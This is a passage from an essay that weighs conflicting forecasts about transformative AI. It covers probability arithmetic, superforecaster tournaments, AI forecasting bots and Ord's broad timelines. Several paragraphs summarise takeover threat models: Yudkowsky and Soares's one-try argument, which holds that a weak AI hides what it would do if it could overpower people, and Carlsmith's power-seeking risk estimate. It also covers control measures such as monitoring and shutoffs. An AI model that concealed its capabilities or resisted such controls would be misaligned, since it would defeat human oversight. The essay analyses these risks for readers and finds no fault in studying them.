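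The rest of the argument depends on the claim that there will be only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs after launch. Amodei thinks engineers can learn a lot beforehand, and in September he described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such lessons will carry over, because an AI that cannot overpower people has no occasion to show what it would do if it could. Experiments on weaker systems cannot fully settle whether the lessons will carry over.

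The book states its conclusion flatly, without a percentage. Published lists usually put Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of catastrophe above 95%. But his claim is conditional, and a person can be nearly certain of it while being much less certain that the catastrophe will happen. Someone who saw a 95% chance that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and a 60% chance that anyone builds it, would put the chance of everyone dying that way at 57%. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop development, which would lower the 60%.

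Other stated odds span almost the whole scale. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who now runs his own company, calls any guess wild but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on AI, puts the chance of human extinction at 10–20%. Amodei's 25% chance of things going very badly could include much more than extinction.

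### Slow and ordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that change will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy and society, but "on the timescale of decades". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

They reach this conclusion by separating three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent AI methods, companies turn them into useful products, and people and organisations then change how they work to use those products. Even very fast progress in methods speeds up the later stages only a little, because each stage has its own limits. A company that makes a product for a risky setting has to learn from real use, and it can't expand that use until the product is safe enough. Self-driving cars spent many years in this position after the first impressive demonstrations.

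Narayanan and Kapoor have the most historical evidence of the three groups. They cite a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases when independent researchers checked it in a hospital. They also cite the slow electrification of factories and an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

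All of this evidence concerns tools that could spread only as fast as people installed them. Alexander suggests that an AI that could redesign a company's work by itself might spread faster. The survey also predates most of the AI agents that businesses now use. The historical cases therefore support the forecast well for AI that remains a tool but less well for the kind of AI that Amodei defines.

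Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people overrate what greater intelligence can achieve. In their view, humans became powerful through technology and institutions, with much the same brains as their distant ancestors, and will keep using AI to extend their own abilities. They argue that people already perform many tasks close to the limit that luck and missing information allow. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test these claims about capability.

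Narayanan and Kapoor also separate control from alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think survival depends on giving a superintelligence the right goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to control AI much as they control other dangerous equipment, with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutoffs. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. Other industries provide evidence that such controls can work. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that they can fail, but Amodei concedes that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, so someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view could treat it as the sort of accident industries learn from.

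They give no probability for their forecast, and they object to basing policy on such probabilities at all. Most of the obstacles they name are also on Amodei's list of things that hold intelligence back. They and Amodei disagree mainly about how long those obstacles will last once millions of AI workers are looking for ways around them.

### Why trust one argument over a crowd

Averaging a crowd's forecasts can hide the view of the one person who knows more than the rest. Suppose 99 people give an event a 10% chance, and one person who has seen decisive evidence gives it 90%. The average is 10.8%. Anyone who could recognise that person should ignore the average and listen to her. People who back a single forecaster on AI usually claim to have recognised her by her inside information, her understanding of a trend, or her explanation of what causes what.

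Heads of AI companies see systems months before outsiders do and know what their staff can do with them. METR's report from inside Anthropic, with its key evidence redacted, shows how much the public can miss. But inside information does not cover every part of a forecast. Amodei told Patel that he was confident the country of geniuses was near but less certain how many years later "the trillions in revenue" would follow, and that a slight miscalculation in spending could sink his company. By his own account, he knows much less about how quickly the economy will respond than about the technology. He has no private data on whether the result will be good. He also has a company to finance, which is a reason to be careful with those of his claims that nobody outside can check.

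Forecasters like trends because they continue even as the news changes. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes Amodei as saying that public opinion swings every few months between believing AI has hit a wall and getting excited about a breakthrough, while underneath there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives the example of AI going in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A forecaster who had extended the trend would have done better than one who reacted to each month's headlines.

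Extending a trend can also go badly wrong. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling, inferred a general law of acceleration and later applied it to thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, makes a more careful version of this argument. He accepts that every individual technology eventually levels off, but he argues that new ones take over and keep the overall curve rising, and from this he dates the singularity to the mid-2040s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that such a forecast depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible, and that neither is guaranteed. A measured trend is good evidence about the next few points of the same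 measurement, but it is weaker evidence about points further ahead or about anything else.

A causal mechanism can support a forecast of something that has never happened, where a base rate is useless. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, soon realized it could work through a chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split others. The first reactor ran nine years later. Szilard's reasoning would have been a better guide than a poll of physicists in 1933. But people remember Szilard because he was right, and few remember the plausible mechanisms that failed. He could also test his mechanism on a small and harmless scale first, which Yudkowsky and Soares cannot do.

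Fisher and Severini doubt that technical knowledge decides these questions. They argue that confident forecasters differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame a prediction should cover and what path technology follows in the long run. Knowing how current AI works helps only a little with those issues. If they are right, the head of an AI company has less advantage over a historian or an economist than the job suggests.

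Someone who finds an argument convincing still has to allow for its being wrong. If A is the claim that the argument is sound and E is the event it predicts, then

P(E) = P(A) × P(E if A is true) + P(not A) × P(E if A is false)

The more a reader trusts an argument, the closer her forecast should be to its conclusion. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is sound, and she puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% if it is and 20% if it isn't. Her overall probability of catastrophe should be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 65%. To reach 90% with the other figures unchanged, she would need to be 93% sure that the argument was sound.

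### Three people who are each 90% sure

Suppose three forecasters each give 90% to a different outcome for the same period: AI transforms the world and it goes well, AI causes a catastrophe, or AI remains an ordinary technology. At most one of these can happen, so consistent probabilities for them add up to 100% or less. The three forecasts add up to 270%, which is at least 170 points too high, or an average of at least about 57 points per forecaster. In general, if n forecasters each give probability p to a different one of n mutually exclusive outcomes, they overstate the probabilities by an average of at least p − 1/n.

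Their confidence makes their average Brier score worse. Whatever happens, at least two of the three will have given 90% to something that didn't happen, and each of them will score 0.81 on that forecast. If the third is right, the average is 0.54. If each had said one third, it would have been 0.22.

The real forecasters have not made claims as neat as this.

| Forecast | Who makes it | Probability stated |
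|---|---|---|
| Fast and good | Amodei | 75% "really, really well", in 2025 |
| Fast and good | Altman | None |
| Fast and catastrophic | Yudkowsky and Soares | None in the book; near certain if anyone builds superintelligence |
| Slow and ordinary | Narayanan and Kapoor | None |

Two of the forecasts do conflict. If Amodei's 75% and a 95% chance of catastrophe from Yudkowsky both apply to a world that builds superintelligence, they add up to 170%, so the two estimates are too high by at least 35 points on average. Amodei did not say that his figure was conditional on superintelligence, so this comparison is approximate. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is compatible with the book's central claim, which could still be true if nobody built a superintelligence for decades. The two sides disagree about whether superintelligence is close and whether people could control it.

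The calculation can't show which forecaster is wrong. If the good outcome has a 90% chance, the other two share the remaining 10%, and the people who predicted those two account for all 170 points of overstatement. Someone who has studied all three arguments and found one much stronger can accept the arithmetic and keep her 90% forecast.

A confident forecaster who disagrees with two others needs a reason that they could not give equally well. All three can say that they have a detailed argument, that they have followed the field for years and that their critics have misunderstood them, and these claims look alike to an outsider. A private test result would be a better reason, and so would a prediction that has already come true and on which the three arguments differ. Without such evidence, an outsider who cannot tell the three forecasters apart has no grounds for giving any of them more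 than about a one-in-three chance of being right.

### Multiplying the steps

A good outcome from fast AI needs several things to go right. Suppose it requires that powerful AI arrives soon, people keep control of it, nobody uses it for terrorism or tyranny, and the benefits reach most people. If each has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

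The remaining 59% is not all catastrophe. It divides according to which step fails first.

| What fails first | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI does not arrive soon | 20% | Slow, possibly ordinary change |
| People lose control of it | 16% | Possible catastrophe |
| Someone misuses it | 13% | Terrorism, war or repression |
| The benefits do not spread | 10% | Great wealth for a few |

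An optimist who cares about the outcome but not the timing should also count good results in the first row. If slow change goes well 70% of the time, that adds 14 percentage points and brings the chance of a good future to 55%. Current AI can contribute to that future, as AlphaFold has already done in biology by predicting the shapes of proteins. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along one route underestimates the chance of a good future when other routes also lead there. If two independent routes each had a 41% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 65%.

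Multiplication also misleads when the steps are correlated and the forecaster treats them as independent. If she knows only that each step has an 80% chance on its own, the chance of all four could be anything from 20%, when the failures never overlap, to 80%, when the steps succeed or fail together. Governments that can keep AI under control may well be good at preventing its misuse, so if they did the first, she should think the second more likely. If the later steps rise to 90%, 90% and 95% for this reason, the chance of all four is 62%.

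Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is a 2015 calculation by the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown strength that should raise his chances in the later ones. Yudkowsky adds that people rarely dare to call a step nearly certain, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

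For AI, some of the correlation between steps makes the optimistic forecast less likely. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, which implies that people are less likely to keep control if powerful AI arrives soon. If the probability of keeping control falls from 80% to 60% and the other steps stay the same, the chance of a fast and good outcome drops from 41% to 31%.

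Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on several steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger into six conditions that would all have to hold by 2070, gave them probabilities from 40% to 95%, and multiplied them to get about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. If the five steps of Yudkowsky and Soares each had a 90% chance given the ones before, the whole argument would have a 59% chance of being right, and reaching 95% would take about 99% on every step. They would reply that the steps support one another and that a superintelligence has many ways to win, so doubting one route does not reduce the danger much. That is a fair reply to doubts about how an AI might win, but it doesn't answer doubts about whether developers get only one try, because every route to the catastrophe depends on that step.

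## The case for following forecasters with good records

Someone who cannot tell which of these arguments is sound could instead ask who has been right before. People who take this approach prefer forecasters with a measured record of accuracy to eminent or persuasive ones, and the pooled view of many people to the view of any one of them. On AI, they would give more weight to the median answer of a panel of superforecasters than to Amodei's dates or Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

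Supporters of this approach claim that turning knowledge into a probability is a separate skill, that some people have much more of it than others, and that scores on resolved questions show who those people are. Their argument doesn't require superforecasters to know more about AI than the people who build it. The evidence is strong for events a year or two away but thin for events decades away, and the one large test that included AI gave an awkward result.

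### Experts and superforecasters

Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking specialists to forecast political and economic events and then checking what happened. *Expert Political Judgment* describes his method. A participant might be asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and would divide ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely each seemed.

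*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results Tetlock published in 2005 before reporting a longer study. In the 2005 results, specialists in their own field struggled to do better than specialists from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple rule that projected past frequencies forward, on questions such as whether a leader would lose office. The data did not show that the experts were no better than chimps throwing darts, though some reviewers exaggerated how badly they had done. Accuracy fell as events got further away, even within the five years that most of the questions covered. How fast it fell depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

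A professional title was therefore a poor guide to accuracy. Tetlock then looked for accurate forecasters in a tournament run for the US intelligence community. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that selecting superforecasters improved accuracy by 25–40% and that training improved it by 8–12%. Pooling forecasts also helped. The Long Now Foundation's summary of a 2015 talk by Tetlock mentions using diverse teams, giving extra weight to the best individuals, and correcting averages for being too cautious, since an event that everyone gives about a 66% chance is probably more likely than that.

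Researchers have also found that accurate forecasters weigh competing arguments more when they explain a forecast, revise it better when evidence arrives, and distinguish finer degrees of uncertainty. They might carry these habits over to unfamiliar subjects, which is the best reason to ask superforecasters about AI. But the evidence for these habits comes from short-range questions, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

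### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock also asked a few questions with much longer horizons. Few people expected forecasters to show skill at 25 years, so he asked these questions rarely, to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock counted people as experts if they worked on the subject. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

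The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate columns show what someone would have scored by always stating how often such events turned out to happen. This is a hard standard to beat because it relies on outcomes nobody knew at the time.

| Horizon | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
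| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores worsen with distance in every column. Part of the reason is that more events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder for any method, including the base rate. The margin over the base rate is a better measure of skill. On borders, forecasters had about a third less error than the base rate at five years but only about an eighth less at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts still had half the error of the base rate at 25 years. (The scores have only two decimals, so these fractions are rough.)

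The nuclear experts gave an average chance of 72% to the declarations that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Expertise did not help with forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for this difference is that engineers understand what it takes to build a bomb far better than political scientists understand what breaks up a country.

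This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, but it is weak. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status, so the experts' success with events that happened reflects only their concern about those three countries. They kept their lead when the researchers scored only the hard cases. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock had also chosen slow-moving subjects with known causes to give forecasters a fair chance.

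Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive have something in common with the nuclear questions, because observers can track computing power and investment much as inspectors track a weapons programme. Forecasts of whether it will turn out well seem closer to the border questions, on which expertise gave no advantage.

Long horizons create a second difficulty, which is stretching a short-range probability over more time. If the chance of an event is f in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

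P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over five years implies a 41% chance over 25. Most participants raised their estimates by less than a constant risk implies, apparently because they stayed close to their first number. The nuclear experts came closest to the constant-risk estimate. However, a forecaster who expects AI research to speed up has a good reason not to assume a constant risk.

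The 1997 group also estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years. The nuclear experts said 5% and the others 13%. There was no nuclear war, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody can know from a single outcome whether the experts judged the danger correctly or were lucky. For 2097 the two groups gave similar forecasts, 40% and 42%, so trusting the experts' record would have made almost no difference to the longer forecast.

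Averages that included enough people beat the typical individual at every horizon, and they helped most at 25 years. At that horizon, a plain average did slightly better than a more elaborate method designed to combine different people's private knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that by then most of the differences between forecasters were random error, which averaging removes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

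Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, pointed out that ordinary tournaments work poorly for the largest dangers, because feedback comes too slowly and it is hard to find short-range events that can serve as proxies for the long-range outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get around these problems. From June to October 2022, it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about 2100.

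The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters could argue with each other. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning and could revise its own forecasts.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they gave bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. Skill at predicting others' answers is called intersubjective accuracy. The participants who were best at it gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That is weak evidence that the risks are low, because people who already hold the most common view will find it easier to predict.

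The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the superforecasters' median chance of extinction was 0.38%. People who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may be about how dangerous the world is in general.

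Following measured records means preferring the superforecasters' 1% forecast. But the tournament could not test whether that forecast is better, and the outcome will provide little evidence. Extinction would leave no one to compare the forecasts. If people are still here in 2100, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should favour the superforecasters by only about 51 to 49, because both groups thought survival was likely.

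The experts were not a typical sample. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). A commenter on the announcement suspected that only experts open to unusual ideas would sign up for months of arguing about the end of the world, and that such people would be more likely to believe in it.

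Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how people are asked to give them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An Institute employee thought the effect would be much smaller among tournament participants, who had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. A reader replied that even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter. The tournament did not measure the size of the effect among its participants.

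*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other, even though both had a financial reason to be persuasive. Some participants blamed the format, in which they exchanged written comments with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Others thought the two camps had formed team loyalties. The Institute later tried a longer exchange about AI alone.

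Because the two groups did not converge, and one's estimate was six times the other's, anyone who wanted to defer to a pooled view still had to choose which group to follow. If discussion had brought them together, they would have produced a single estimate drawing on both the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgment.

### What had come true by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares scores on the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, 0.18 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant,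 or roughly at the third percentile.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, enough to move an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. This strongly supports pooling forecasts. The evidence for individual skill is weaker, because individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The pooled median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The choice of questions favored both rules, since many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that move slowly.

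Predicting no change and extrapolating trends don't help much in forecasting transformative AI. A forecaster who predicted no change would have been right about AGI every year so far, but would have no warning before the year she was wrong. The trends a forecaster could extrapolate, such as benchmark scores, do not measure AGI itself.

Both groups did badly on the AI questions. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to the result that occurred.

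| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they were not simply too pessimistic about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines did.

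The experts were closer on all four AI results. They gave the Olympiad result a higher probability by a ratio of 8.6/2.3, which is evidence of nearly 4 to 1 in their favour. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because the results are not independent. A general underestimate of how fast AI was improving would have produced all four misses. The fair ratio is probably closer to that of a single result, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

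That still counts against the rule of following measured records. The superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on AI, even though the two groups were equally accurate overall. Averaging the superforecasters' forecasts could not have corrected this, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, and most of them had made the same error. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew most people's attention to language models, but the experts were also forecasting before that release.

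The Institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters' estimates of extinction risk were spread across the same range as everyone else's, so asking them would not have settled the argument.

One reason may be the choice of questions. The Institute found that the participants most and least worried about AI disagreed sharply about extinction but largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. If two people forecast the same benchmark scores, the results can't be used to tell which of them is right about 2100. Scoring more questions of this kind would measure short-range skill more precisely, but only questions on which the two groups disagree would help with this problem.

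Some of the questions on which superforecasters and experts disagree will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, someone who had trusted the groups equally should favour the experts by 90 to 10. If he does not, she should favour the superforecasters by only 52 to 48, because both groups thought it unlikely. The result could therefore lower trust in the superforecasters on AI much more than it could raise it.

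### Ninety-five older predictions

Another way to get a record is to look up past predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, started from a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year.

Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor because people who predict human-level AI may never find out whether they were right. Experts judge well when they find out quickly, as weather forecasters do every day. Armstrong and Sotala added that people are fairly good at predicting how long a known kind of work will take but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Forecasters who say AI needs only more computing power and effort are claiming that building it is a known kind of work, and many of those in the database never argued for that claim.

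The experts' predicted dates were commonly fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was about 15 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and those had typically put human-level AI a similar number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke, that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

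Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how someone arrived at a prediction, which Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread as recording whether that person was an expert. As a result, several people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, so the original claim is not evidence against experts.

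Armstrong then sorted the predictions made since 2000 by the forecaster's background. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and 8% gave one more than 75 years ahead. Among other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%. This difference is to be expected, since people who choose to work on AGI presumably do so because they think it is achievable. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes the same bias and publishers' tendency to prefer optimistic predictions, but concludes that such forecasts could still be fairly informative.

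The database cannot show how accurate AI forecasters are. By 2012, only predictions with early dates could have failed, so any list of failures would contain only forecasts that were too optimistic. Few of the predictions included a probability that could be scored, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on long-term risks, adds that sometimes no one kept the data needed to check an old long-range forecast. The habit of saying "twenty years" also doesn't prove that twenty years is wrong. A forecaster who said it in 2012 was predicting 2032, which is also the Metaculus date for the first general AI system.

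### AI systems as forecasters

In 2026, AI systems began to join the forecasters with good records. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that gives AI systems and superforecasters the same questions, and that year it published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

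Other comparisons are less favourable to the bots. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question. Chance could easily explain a lead that small, which was down from 20 points a year earlier. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, notes that the professionals had won every comparison so far. It also shows that a bot's rank depends heavily on whom it competes with. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, one bot finished 33rd among 1,130 humans, and also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

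Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. Many of the benchmark's questions concern sports results or climate records, which a system can answer largely from databases. An AI system may also be copying market prices instead of forecasting. Good Judgment cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's.

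Whether AI forecasters are slightly ahead of or behind human ones hardly matters for AI timelines, because these results all concern events that were months away. The Metaculus tournament scored 173 bots on 297 questions, all of which resolved between January and May 2026. Like a human superforecaster, an AI forecaster with a superb record on such questions still lacks a record on long-range ones. If it gets some of its accuracy from market prices, it will have nothing comparable to copy for 2050. Pooling many AI forecasts may also help less than pooling people's, since systems trained on much the same text will tend to make the same mistakes.

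Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and he discusses two explanations. One is bad luck. Good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and because the AI questions all depend on the same underlying rate of progress, one underestimate between 2022 and 2026 could account for all the misses. In that case, their future forecasts should be about right. The other explanation is that their method fails on AI. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it a little, which beats reasoning from grand theories on almost every subject. AI may be an exception, because one such theory, that systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and data, has kept being right.

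The misses so far fit both explanations, and people who disagree about whether to follow superforecasters on AI disagree mostly about which one is right. If the first is right, it makes sense to keep trusting superforecasters and to expect their errors to fall on both sides. If the second is right, their method doesn't suit AI, and the better their record elsewhere, the more firmly they will hold to it.

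Asking an AI forecaster to adopt the other camp's assumptions doesn't help. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that a system instructed to believe in short timelines will raise its estimates on every AI question without working out what those timelines imply. When the Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they also did much worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen if a policy passed. Most of what a government wants to know about AI is conditional.

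Alexander describes an experiment that is impossible with people, in which researchers would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI system and then ask it to forecast them. In principle, a system that knew nothing after 1930 could answer thousands of questions about the following decades, and researchers could score its forecasts immediately. That would produce the long-range record that no human forecaster has, and the questions could include events without precedent at the time, such as nuclear weapons. Researchers would have to be sure that no trace of later events remained, and even then the test would measure only skill at forecasting the twentieth century.

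## The case for a broad probability distribution

Readers who can't tell which argument is sound, and who doubt that a good short-range record carries over to AI, still need a view on the dates. In *Broad Timelines*, his 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord says they should spread their probability over a long range of years, which he calls the correct response to persistent disagreement among experts.

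Ord's main reason for a broad distribution is that there are capable people on each side. Anyone confident that transformative AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032 must believe that the well-informed people who expect it in the 2040s are almost certainly wrong. But when two equally able people disagree, each is closer to the truth only about half the time. Many of the people who disagree also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

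He adds that many of these people are much less sure of their dates than their reputations suggest. Public debate reduces each person's forecast to a single year, and those years look incompatible even when the full probability distributions overlap.

### What individual distributions look like

Ord's leading example is Daniel Kokotajlo. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI as good as top human experts was 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. He considered 2028 the most likely year, yet gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then.

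The mode and the median differ because the distribution is lopsided. AI can't arrive in the past, so there is little room for it to arrive much earlier than the most likely year, but it could arrive decades later. The probability spread thinly over those later years is called the tail, and it makes the median later than the mode.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term, which puts 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on all later terms. The most likely year falls in the current term, but the next term is more likely as a whole, so the "most likely" time of arrival depends on whether one counts in years or terms. There is still a 65% chance that arrival falls outside the next term.

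Kokotajlo's dates moved earlier after Ord wrote. By his debate with Erdil in November 2026, he thought a similar target had a more than 50% chance of being reached before 2029. That is a big change, but he had already put more than a quarter of his probability before 2029.

Ord's distribution is broader. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that has doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from about 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. He gave the same median and a similar interval in a July interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

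These figures also imply a yearly chance of arrival. If S is the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived, then over a period of n years

yearly chance = 1 − (S at the end / S at the start)^(1/n)

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Yearly chance, if it has not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2029 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 2029–2031 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 2031–2038 | 30% | 6.5% |
| 2038–2126 | 40% | 1.8% |
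| Later or never | 10% | |

In Ord's distribution, the yearly chance rises into the 2030s and then falls by about 70%, which fits his reasoning. AI companies have increased their computing power partly by spending more and by taking over chip capacity once used for other things, and neither can go on indefinitely. If scaling up has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, he thinks AGI may need new ideas. So although his interval is almost a century wide, it still depends on a view of how AI progress works.

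Other forecasts have a similar shape. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, who was then forecasting AI at Open Philanthropy, each gave a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord notes that the three curves had similar shapes, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a lot despite very different medians. He also cites Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

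On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% probability to dates after 2045, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because smart people such as Narayanan and Kapoor think such dates are possible. Among forecasters who expect fast progress, he favors Eli Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's, partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons". The outside view means judging a case by how similar cases, or other people's judgments, have turned out.

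Amodei's forecast of "almost certainly no later than 2030" is narrow, and it can't be reconciled with Erdil's just because both have tails. To argue against Amodei, Ord has to rely on his first argument, about the quality of the people who disagree.

### How a most likely year became a prediction

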